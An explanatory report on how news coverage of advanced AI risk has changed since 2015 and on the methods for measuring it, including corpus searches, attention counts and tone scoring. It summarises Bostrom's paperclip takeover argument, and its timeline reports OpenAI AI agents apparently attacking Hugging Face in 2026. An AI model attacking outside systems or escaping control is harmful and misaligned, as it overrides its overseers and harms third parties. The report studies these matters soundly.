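# How News Coverage of Advanced AI Risk Changed After 2015, and How Such Change Is Measured

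## Coverage of AI risk around 2015 and the claim that it improved afterwards

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The idea reached mainstream news in 2014 and 2015, often under headlines about killer robots. Some people in AI safety, the field that works to prevent such an outcome, think journalists then learned to report the idea more accurately and sympathetically, and that conferences and open letters helped. Others think coverage became increasingly panicked, or that the press has mostly followed the AI industry's lead.

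The best-known argument for the risk comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 write-up by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out its steps. Machines may come to match people at nearly all intellectual work, and could then quickly become far more intelligent than people. Such a machine might work as an agent, selecting whatever actions best serve a goal, and the goal its programmers wrote down might differ from what they wanted. In Bostrom's example, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. This could happen without malice or misunderstanding. People would lose out much as other species have lost out to people, because something more capable is competing for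 the same resources. Open Philanthropy called the argument highly speculative but still thought the risk worth preparing for.

The same articles also cover several other worries about AI, none of which requires a machine to escape control. One is bias, or unfair treatment by systems already in use, such as software that rejects loan applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. Another is job loss, which can happen even when machines work exactly as intended. A third is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Much of the fear about these weapons concerns the governments and armed groups that would deploy them.

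### How the subject reached the news

Bostrom published his argument as a book, *Superintelligence*, in the middle of 2014. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits him and the physicist Stephen Hawking with bringing the idea mainstream attention. Hawking gave his warning in a BBC interview that aired on 2 December 2014. The interview was about an upgrade to the system that let him speak, and because the system used a basic form of AI, the BBC asked him about the technology. He answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his answer and added that others were less gloomy. The next day, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell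 end of human race* compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films.

A month after that, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. Musk, Bostrom and the founders of DeepMind attended, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and sat on the organising committee. Superintelligence was only part of the programme. One long session covered the economy, another how and when human-level AI might arrive, a third law and ethics, and a fourth, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", machines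 that rapidly improve themselves.

The conference produced the 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which FLI published that January. AI Magazine's *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015) later printed it under ten names, including Russell, the three DeepMind founders and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society. The letter asked for research on getting the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. A longer document attached to it listed loss of control as one topic among many, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories thought they were endorsing work on that topic. Some outlets nevertheless reported the letter as a warning of doom, and later that month Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) referred to "the great AI panic of 2015". Musk gave FLI $10 million for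 research grants around the same time, which also made news.

In July 2015, FLI published another open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh presented it at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires. By the end of the year, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed, according to the FLI newsletter *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015). It lists Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, among the prominent signatories. But supporting the ban did not necessarily mean worrying about superintelligence. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports that LeCun told a symposium in December that he could think of no reason to build self-preservation into machines, and that he did not care to spend time on human-level AI.

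News coverage did not always distinguish autonomous weapons from advanced AI risk. *Don't think of a killer robot* (2015), a complaint from inside the AI research community, said that coverage around the Buenos Aires conference had been about autonomous weapons, and blamed both researchers and reporters for this. Anyone who counts "killer robot" stories from 2015 as coverage of advanced AI risk will therefore include many that are about something else.

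### Who said that coverage improved

FLI's own accounts of 2015 are jubilant, but mostly not about the quality of journalism. Conn opened her newsletter with a *Washington Post* article which argued that the movement for beneficial AI had gone mainstream that year, and added that FLI was excited to have helped. She listed outlets that had covered the January letter, including *Wired*, the *Financial Times* and the BBC, without asking whether they had covered it well. Her list of achievements included the BBC even though *Popular Science* had singled out the BBC's headline as false.

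The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that had worked on the problem for years, gave a similar account. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), its director Nate Soares recalled that twelve months earlier long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI "were simply not a part of mainstream discussions" of the technology's effects on society. Soares placed the turning point at the Puerto Rico conference, where he had expected objections and found agreement. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), by Malo Bourgon, attributed growing interest to both the conference and the response to Bostrom's book. Eight years after Soares's post, a forum post titled *The Overton Window widens* (2023) made a similar claim about a new wave of articles. Its author spent about an hour collecting examples from the *New York Times*, *TIME* and other outlets, and concluded that AI risk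 was "becoming more mainstream", but explicitly did not claim that all the messaging was of high quality. An hour's search for favourable examples cannot show how common such articles were.

All of these are claims that more people were discussing the subject, and doing so respectably. Claims that journalists did their job better are much harder to find. The clearest is a single bullet point in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff had the impression that popular articles had recently begun to describe worries about AI safety a little more accurately, and to show more sympathy for the people who raised them. They added that they did not know how large the shift had been or how much FLI's grants programme had contributed to it. The page cites no articles and gives no count. In April 2017, "recently" would also more naturally refer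 to the previous year or so than to January 2015.

Everyone quoted so far as saying that coverage improved had a stake in the claim. FLI was reporting its own achievements to its supporters. MIRI had just received $300,000 in grants from FLI, and it published Soares's post the day before opening its summer fundraiser, which brought in $632,011, its largest total up to then. Open Philanthropy had put $1,186,000 into the FLI grants programme it was assessing, and FLI staff reviewed the page before it was published. The claim may still be true, since funders and campaigners read many of these articles and may well notice a change before anyone else does. But they hoped for the change and gave no sample of articles to support their impression, so the claim still needs to be tested.

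The same people also made remarks that count against the claim that coverage improved, and these deserve more weight because they did not flatter the campaign. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that trying to raise the profile of AI risk could contribute to "non-nuanced or inaccurate portrayals of risk in the media", and that he believed it already had to some degree. He wrote this eleven months before the hopeful bullet point appeared. Coverage may have got worse and then better, or colleagues in one organisation may have had different impressions of it.

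Conn also criticized the press, opening *The AI Wars* in December 2015 with a complaint about "media fear mongering". The following April, she published *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a rebuttal of two articles in the online magazine *Slate* (Conn, 2016). She accused one of misunderstanding how an AI could pursue a goal without having feelings, and the other of inventing a position and attributing it to Russell. She acknowledged that *Slate* ran a reasonable interview with Russell two days after the second article, but thought such remedies were rare. Both articles criticized AI safety researchers, so Conn was judging their accuracy as a party to the dispute. Her complaints still show that FLI did not think the problem was solved a year after Puerto Rico.

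People who doubted the danger also complained. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to news coverage of long-term AI risk and blamed Bostrom for it, judging from the reply to him in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Two rival readings, and the events since

Against the claim that coverage improved, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that it became a panic, in which journalists put possible extinction ahead of present harms. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* gives *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", as an example. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* offers a different account, summing up several studies as showing, roughly, that AI coverage stayed led by industry and mostly favourable throughout. These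 two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Weiss-Blatt is criticising articles that discuss extinction, while the Reuters Institute is describing AI news in general, which can be mostly favourable even if a small number of stories are alarming.

Most of the coverage in dispute appeared long after Open Philanthropy recorded its impression. The main events were these:

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use.
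- **March 2023:** FLI's Pause letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and draws thousands of signatures and what *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* calls a round of mainstream press coverage.
- **May 2023:** The extinction statement, 22 words long and organised by the Center for AI Safety, ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **October 2025:** FLI's superintelligence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.
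- **July 2026:** OpenAI finds that its own AI agents probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as its technical report of August 2026 relates.
- **By August 2026:** More than 1,000 employees of AI companies have asked for an option to slow development down, according to FLI's newsletter of 1 August.

### Five measures and a cause

The claim that coverage of AI risk improved is too vague to test. Researchers who study news usually use content analysis, in which they sort a corpus (a set of articles chosen by outlet, date and search terms) into categories by written rules. To do this they have to decide what to measure, and "improved" could mean at least five different things.

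- *Attention* is how much coverage the subject gets, as a number of articles or as a share of a stated total.
- *Tone* is how positive or negative an article's language or outlook is.
- *Framing* is the selection and emphasis by which an article defines a problem, its causes, its moral weight and its remedy.
- *Accuracy* is how well the article's claims match a stated yardstick, which might be the source it reports, expert opinion or the facts.
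- *Sympathy* is how far the article presents the concern as one that a reasonable person could hold, whether or not the writer agrees.

These measures can give very different results for the same article. Suppose a newspaper interviews a computer scientist who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction this century. The reporter explains her reasons fairly, quotes a colleague who thinks she is wrong, and mocks neither. Software that scores tone by counting gloomy words will rate the article as very negative because it is full of words like "extinction" and "catastrophe". A human coder asked about sympathy will rate it near the top of the scale. The article scores well on accuracy when compared with what the scientist said, but her forecast may score poorly when compared with what most AI researchers believe. Its frame is loss of control, with more safety research as the remedy. A count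 of articles gives it the same weight as a tabloid page with a picture of a red-eyed robot.

A column that dismisses a scientist's warning about AI and promises that AI will cure cancer is positive in tone but unsympathetic to her concerns. If newspapers replaced such columns with interviews that took her warning seriously, coverage would become more negative in tone but more sympathetic, and a study that measured only tone would make the change look like growing panic. Open Philanthropy's bullet point invites this confusion by saying that the "tone" of articles changed and then describing a change in accuracy and sympathy. Measuring positive language therefore can't confirm or refute its claim.

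Part of the claim is that the conference, the letters or the grants caused the change in coverage and did not merely precede it. This is difficult to show for 2015 because Bostrom's book and Hawking's interview both came before the Puerto Rico conference, so attention was already rising when the researchers met. Reporters did not attend, so the conference could affect the news only indirectly, through the letter, Musk's donation and whatever participants later told journalists. FLI made efforts to reach the media. It held a media outreach dinner in San Francisco in June 2015, with Russell among the speakers, and its founders and grant recipients gave radio interviews during the year. The book, the celebrity warnings, the letters and the donation all came within about twelve months, so simply comparing articles from before and after 2015 cannot show which of them mattered.

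## Attention: how much coverage there is

A change in attention, or the amount of coverage a subject gets, is the easiest change in coverage to measure because researchers can count articles without judging their quality. But the three common ways of measuring it can give opposite answers.

One is to count articles. Another is to work out the subject's share of all the news in the same outlets, and a third is to work out its share of news about AI. Here is an invented newspaper in two different years:

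| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Articles about AI | 200 | 2,000 |
| Articles about advanced AI risk | 20 | 100 |
| Advanced AI risk as a share of all news | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| Advanced AI risk as a share of AI news | 10% | 5% |

The number of articles about advanced AI risk rises fivefold. Their share of all news rises slightly more than sixfold, because the newspaper now publishes fewer articles. But their share of AI news halves, because coverage of other AI topics, such as chatbots and chip companies, has grown faster. A campaigner who wants people to hear about the risk at all will care most about the first two figures, while anyone who suspects that the press treats AI mainly as a menace, or mainly as a business opportunity, needs the third.

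### Building a corpus

All three measures depend on the corpus, which a researcher builds by choosing an archive and a list of outlets, writing a search query, and removing duplicates.

Nexis and ProQuest are commercial databases that hold the text of many newspapers. GDELT is a free project that monitors online news around the world and lets researchers search for links to articles. Media Cloud is a research tool that maintains lists of news sites by country. Researchers can also use a newspaper's own archive, as Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz did with the *New York Times* archive for 1986 to 2016.

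For *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) searched ProQuest for "large language model", "ChatGPT" and the names of several other models in news from January 2018 to November 2023, and found 38,199 articles. They removed duplicates and articles not in English, then read a random sample of 100 and found that many were unrelated to the subject. A search for Google's PaLM model, for example, also finds the word "palm". They therefore required each model's name to appear alongside its company's name, which left 24,827 articles. The examples they give from this final set still include a *USA Today* feature on the kit homes Sears sold in the early twentieth century.

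Researchers also have to decide what counts as news. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 3,076 of those 24,827 articles, or about 12%, while the *New York Times* supplied 128. Article counts from this corpus therefore reflect companies' announcements as well as journalists' decisions about what to cover.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT for 40 AI-related keywords in outlets from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 921,057 links. They then kept only the outlets on a Media Cloud list, to exclude aggregators and press-release sites, which left 178,172 links. Their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these, because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or an account. The articles they could analyse were about 3% of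 the original links, and came disproportionately from outlets that anyone can read for free.

### How a count can rise when coverage has not

Missing articles distort a trend only if the proportion missing changes from year to year, which it often does. Older web pages have had more time to disappear, so a researcher who downloads ten years of articles today will probably miss more of the early ones, and coverage will seem to have grown. A newspaper can also drop out of the corpus when it introduces a paywall partway through the period, or appear in it when it removes one.

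The set of outlets in an archive also changes. If a database adds 200 local newspapers in 2020, it will contain more articles on almost every subject for 2021. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for this if the new outlets write about AI roughly as often as the old ones, but not if they are technology sites, which write about it more often.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, about harm involving AI, provides a real example of a widening search. It added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, according to its roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026). Its editor had been searching Balkan and other south-eastern European news sources for missed cases, and some of the additions describe older events. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents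 and controversies* (2025) warns. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, used the same database to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Much of that rise may be real, but it's impossible to tell from the figures alone how much came from more thorough searching.

Syndication, in which many outlets print the same story, also complicates counting. If forty newspapers print AFP's report of Hawking's warning, a database may hold forty copies of one article. Counting every copy makes sense for estimating how many readers could have seen the story, but original reporting is better measured by counting it once. Either method is fine if used consistently. But if newspapers cut staff and rely more on agencies, a count that includes copies will rise even though nobody is doing more reporting. Xian and colleagues identified duplicates by title, content and publisher. If all three had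 to match, the same agency story in two newspapers counted twice.

The safest approach is to follow a fixed list of outlets whose articles are available for the whole period, and to remove duplicate articles by the same rule throughout. But this leaves out every outlet founded since the start date.

### What search terms miss and what they wrongly catch

Researchers judge a search by its precision and its recall. Precision is the proportion of the articles it returns that are really about the subject. Recall is the proportion of all the articles about the subject that it returns. Suppose 100 articles about advanced AI risk exist, and a search returns 80 articles, of which 60 are about advanced AI risk. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Someone who knows both can recover the true number:

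true number = articles returned × precision ÷ recall = 80 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 100

Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the results. Recall is harder, because the researcher has to find articles that the search missed, for instance by reading a random sample of everything that mentions AI.

A poor search can still show the right trend if its precision and recall stay constant, but a change in either can create a false trend. Suppose a search returns 100 articles one year and 200 a few years later, all of them relevant, but its recall rises from 40% to 80% because journalists have adopted the phrase it looks for. The true number of relevant articles was 250 in both years. Such shifts in recall are a serious problem for measuring coverage of advanced AI risk, because the vocabulary has changed a lot since 2014.

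A search for "existential risk" misses articles about some of the best-known statements on the subject unless the articles also use that phrase. Musk called AI an existential *threat*, Hawking spoke of the end of the human race, and the extinction statement refers to "the risk of extinction from AI". The search also wrongly includes articles that mention AI in passing while discussing climate change or pandemics, which researchers call existential risks too, and articles that call AI an existential risk to a company or a profession.

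"AI safety" can refer to preventing human extinction, but also to the safety of self-driving cars or to keeping children away from unsuitable chatbots. According to MarketingProfs' *The Incredible Growth of AI-Related Terms in Media Reports*, a marketing site's summary of ten years of data from online newspapers and magazines, use of the term has spiked since 2022. This is weak evidence about coverage of advanced AI risk, because the data don't separate these meanings. The British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, so a search for "AI safety" may miss later articles about it.

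"Superintelligence" is more specific, and a search for it would find most discussions of Bostrom's book. The search would miss articles that refer only to "killer robots" or "rogue AI". It would also miss those that say "superintelligent" or "super intelligent", unless the researcher allows for different endings and spellings. The word now has a commercial meaning too. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so the search would also count stories about salaries there.

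Combining several phrases improves recall but usually lowers precision, so a researcher who does this needs to read a sample of results from the start and end of the period.

### AI risk in the Wall Street Journal

The longest recent series comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which examines whether news about AI risks helps to explain stock returns. Shen identified 7,787 "AI-risk" articles among the 387,051 that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022.

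An article qualified if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or "AI", and at least one of 139 risk words. The risk words were forms of 22 common roots, including "threat", "crisis", "worry" and "doubt". The AI term and the risk word did not have to be related or in the same sentence. One qualifying article was about Harvard's endowment. The threats in it came from the government, and AI appeared only because MIT had mentioned the "beneficial use of artificial intelligence".

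Shen checked for this problem. Software sorted the articles into 18 topics by which words tended to occur together, and Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each topic, with a language model as a second reader. The results add up to 165 of 360 articles (46%) that discussed a harm from AI, ranging from 18 of 20 in a topic about chatbots and AI models to none in a topic about market analysts. These articles were not a random sample, so 46% is not an estimate of precision for the whole series, but false hits were clearly common. Shen removed the four worst topics before studying share prices, but the percentages for 2016 and 2025 come from the keyword search before that removal.

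False hits also inflate the trend. Suppose 30% of the newspaper's articles contain one of the risk words for reasons unrelated to AI, which is plausible for a business newspaper. If 1% of articles mention AI, then 0.3% will contain both a risk word and a mention of AI by chance. If 25% mention AI, the share rises to 7.5%. These invented numbers nearly reproduce Shen's series without any articles about the dangers of AI. The real rise can't all be chance, since many of the articles Shen read did discuss harm. But the series does not separate growing attention to AI risk from growing attention to AI. To separate them, Shen would have to divide the number of matching articles by the number that mention AI.

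Even the genuine hits are mostly about something other than advanced AI risk. They include an article on the Hollywood strikes, where writers feared that AI would replace them, and one on hackers who use AI. Another has an interview-style headline about a "Godfather of AI" who is still worried about human extinction, but it counts the same as the others in the percentages. Shen later matched the topics to seven categories of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The category closest to loss of control, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", received a weight of zero. The newspaper may still have covered the subject, because Shen matched whole topics, not individual articles, and the method reduces weaker matches to exactly zero.

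The series still gives a rough upper limit on coverage. Nearly all articles about AI killing everyone use some form of "risk", "danger", "threat" or "fear", so Shen's search probably caught almost all of them. If so, no more than about one *Wall Street Journal* article in 300 was about advanced AI risk in 2016, and the real figure was probably far lower. Shen also reports that the share was low before 2016, so any change in 2015 involved very little of the newspaper's coverage.

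### AI harms as a share of AI news

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website that automatically collects news of harm from AI. Its way of measuring attention shows why the denominator matters. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data comes from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one "event". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and everything else.

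The front page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, states that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk about the monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising while the rate per AI event is stable. These accounts differ slightly, but in both the rise in the count comes from the growth of AI news as a whole. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found a tenfold rise in AI news in the six months after ChatGPT's launch.

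Suppose a monitor finds 100 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one month, and 300 among 33,000 in a month three years later. The count has tripled, but the share has fallen from 1% to about 0.9%. Someone who saw only the count might conclude that the press had turned against AI. The lower share could be misread as a sign that AI had become safer or that journalists had lost interest in its harms, when a large increase in product launches would be enough to explain it.

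The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share changes. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even as the number of reports about it grows.

The OECD's counts also have problems. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and was still relabelling older records when it described the method, so comparisons across that date are unsafe until the relabelling is complete. It also adds articles to an event for only four days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that later articles may then appear as separate events, so a long-running story can be counted several times. The same paper found 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor and 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident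 Database. The totals differ tenfold mainly because the two projects collect and define AI harms in the news differently.

Hardly any of this concerns advanced AI risk. The monitor's entries for October 2026 include job cuts at Barclays, a South Korean man who used smart glasses to cheat in an exam, and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres. One entry has "AI Safety Concerns" in its headline but is about a humanoid robot that can lift cars and perform martial arts.

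### Counts of extinction and apocalypse

There is much less evidence about coverage of advanced AI risk itself. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with interest picking up from around 2017 (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, University of Nottingham blog, 2023). When she limited the search to British newspapers, she found about 200. That is a small number for a whole country's press over so many years, but searching for this phrase misses many relevant articles, so the true total was probably a good deal higher.

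Not all of the search results were relevant, either. The earliest British result, from the *Daily Telegraph* in 2007, was an excited article about a television series on the future of science. Others covered the open letters against autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017, or a 2018 report about people misusing AI. The search missed a BBC summary of the dangers the Center for AI Safety listed at the time of the extinction statement, which Nerlich had to add from elsewhere. She gives no yearly figures for Britain, so we can't tell from her search how large the increase was, only that most of the English-language articles appeared after 2015.

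A study of American newspapers found a similar trend. In The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, two academics describe collecting every article from 1980 to 2023 that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. They removed those mainly about religion or entertainment, which would have excluded most reviews of films like *Terminator*, and found 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was "practically absent" through 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear war. Because the list of newspapers was fixed, new outlets can't have caused the rise. But the search will have favoured dramatic coverage, since a sober article about Bostrom's argument might never use the word "apocalypse". An article could also count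 for AI while being mainly about something else.

These results are consistent with the impression that the subject went mainstream in 2015, since a few prominent articles in the *Financial Times* and on the BBC can make a subject respectable without adding much to total coverage. But the large increase in volume seems to have come later, especially in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of news mentions of "existential risk" or "superintelligence" that runs to 2026, so it is unclear whether advanced AI risk has stayed as prominent in the news since 2023, or what share of AI news it now makes up.

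## Tone: how positive or negative the coverage is

People who complain about AI coverage often object to its tone. According to the Reuters Institute, computer scientists at technology companies complain in private about relentlessly negative stories that focus too much on "killer robots". Critics of the industry complain that reporters repeat its promises. Software can score thousands of articles for tone quickly and cheaply, so many researchers have tried to find out who is right, though they haven't all measured the same thing.

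Some studies measure emotional language, or how many cheerful and gloomy words an article contains. Others measure optimism, or whether the article suggests AI's future will be good or bad. Others measure approval of a particular product or company. A report about software that finds deadly tumours early is full of grim words but optimistic about AI. A profile of a company that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously may approve of the company while being pessimistic about the technology.

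The choice between measuring sentiment and measuring outlook may not matter much for everyday AI news. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* rated 40 articles about AI on both, and found 34 positive or neutral in sentiment and 35 neutral or optimistic in outlook. The choice matters more for articles about advanced AI risk, which often describe an impressive technology and a frightening future together.

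### How researchers score tone

The oldest automatic method is the word list. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculates what percentage of an article's words belong to categories such as positive or negative emotion. Its Tone score combines these into one number, which is higher for more positive articles. VADER, a word list designed for social media posts, scores how positive or negative each word is and adjusts for neighbouring words such as "not" and "very". Word lists need little computing power and give the same text the same score every time, but they don't identify what a sentence is about.

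Researchers can measure tone by showing several people the same passage, asking each of them a question about it, and averaging their answers. This is slow and expensive, and the raters often disagree.

Language models also take account of context, and they cost much less than people. However, their answers depend on the model and on how the researcher words the question. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) wrote eight versions of their question about tone and picked one at random for each article. The odds that a model answered "positive" rather than "negative" were about 1.6 times as high with one version as with another. But *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of news about psychedelic drugs, found that a model's scores closely matched those of 29 people and were more consistent. Even a consistent model can still answer a different question from the one the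 researcher meant to ask.

Consider how each method would score this invented sentence:

> The company's brilliant new chatbot works so well that its own creators fear losing control of its successors.

A simple word list would find two positive words, "brilliant" and "well", and two negative ones, "fear" and "losing". Each pair makes up 11% of the sentence's 18 words, so they cancel out and the sentence scores as neutral. VADER's score would also depend on the strength its list assigns to each word. A reader would probably call the sentence pessimistic about the future of AI, but would say it approves of the chatbot. One version of Piper and Pearman's question is whether the story represents AI positively, negatively or neutrally, and a language model could reasonably give any of those answers.

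### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured optimism about AI in the *New York Times* from January 1986 to mid-2016. They collected all of the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published in that period and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", of which there were more than 8,000.

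Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed, from a list that included better healthcare, job losses and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz discarded the irrelevant paragraphs and averaged the ratings for the rest. An article counted as optimistic if its average was above the midpoint of the scale, and as pessimistic if it was below.

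The workers agreed 97% of the time about whether a paragraph was relevant, but only 70% of the time about whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so any single paragraph's rating is fairly unreliable. Random errors matter less in a total for thirty years, because they tend to cancel out.

Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the period. The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic and pessimistic articles both became much more common, so a reader who mainly remembered the pessimistic ones could easily have wrongly concluded by 2015 that the newspaper had turned against AI.

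Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of their study. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments. Their category covers people losing control of powerful AI systems, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, so it is fairly close to advanced AI risk.

However, the trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a mention if just one of the three workers had ticked the box. They chose this rule after checking how it performed for a different concern, military uses of AI:

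| Votes needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring two votes would have removed the false hits but lost 41% of the real ones. The recall figures are too high, because Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. If the one-vote rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were real. They didn't check the rule on loss of control, which may be harder to recognise than a military robot. The rise is probably real, but "more than tripled" is a rough estimate.

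Fast and Horvitz's data also end too early to test Open Philanthropy's impression that articles had become more accurate and sympathetic. The data include Hawking's interview, the 2015 letter and the first year or so of reactions, but stop almost a year before Open Philanthropy recorded that impression. They do show that the worry was in the news well before 2015. One example is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

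### Later studies and why they disagree

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the belief that the press is hostile to AI, and in particular that its use of *Terminator* imagery does harm. They concluded that their results did not bear out the complaint that coverage is slanted against AI.

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, also found more optimism than pessimism. They collected 10,089 articles about AI and automation that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published between 1985 and 2020, and read every tenth one, 1,039 in total. They sorted these into ten categories, ranging from "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein monster". The three most common were "Helping hand", which is optimistic, and "Shortcoming" and "Conflict", which are both pessimistic. The lead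 of optimistic coverage therefore seems less secure than the overall conclusion suggests.

A more recent study, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, found that coverage was becoming gloomier. For this master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) used LIWC to score 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets. Their tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, with a margin of error of about 0.008 either way, although Paluch had predicted that it would become more positive. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between articles.) The total decline over seven years was about 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average article at the end of 2024 was gloomier than about 59% of articles at the start of 2018. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but few readers would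 notice it.

These findings do not necessarily contradict each other, since coverage can be mostly positive and still become slightly more negative. The studies also differ in which outlets they cover, what the articles are about, whether they use headlines or full text, and how they measure tone, any of which can change the result.

**Outlets.** Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had trained students read 208 articles about AI from three American newspapers. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Overall, 46% emphasised AI's benefits and 37% its costs, but the newspapers differed greatly:

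| | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% | 17% |

The overall lead for benefits comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

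Politics may explain part of the difference. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2024) analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, largely because they worried more that AI would worsen social bias. A corpus with more conservative outlets will therefore tend to have more positive coverage of AI. Paluch partly avoided this problem by allowing each outlet its own starting level, so the decline in tone is not simply due to more negative outlets publishing a larger share of the articles.

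Tone also varied with whom reporters quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers discussing their own systems as having a stake. The difference does not prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the people who made it.

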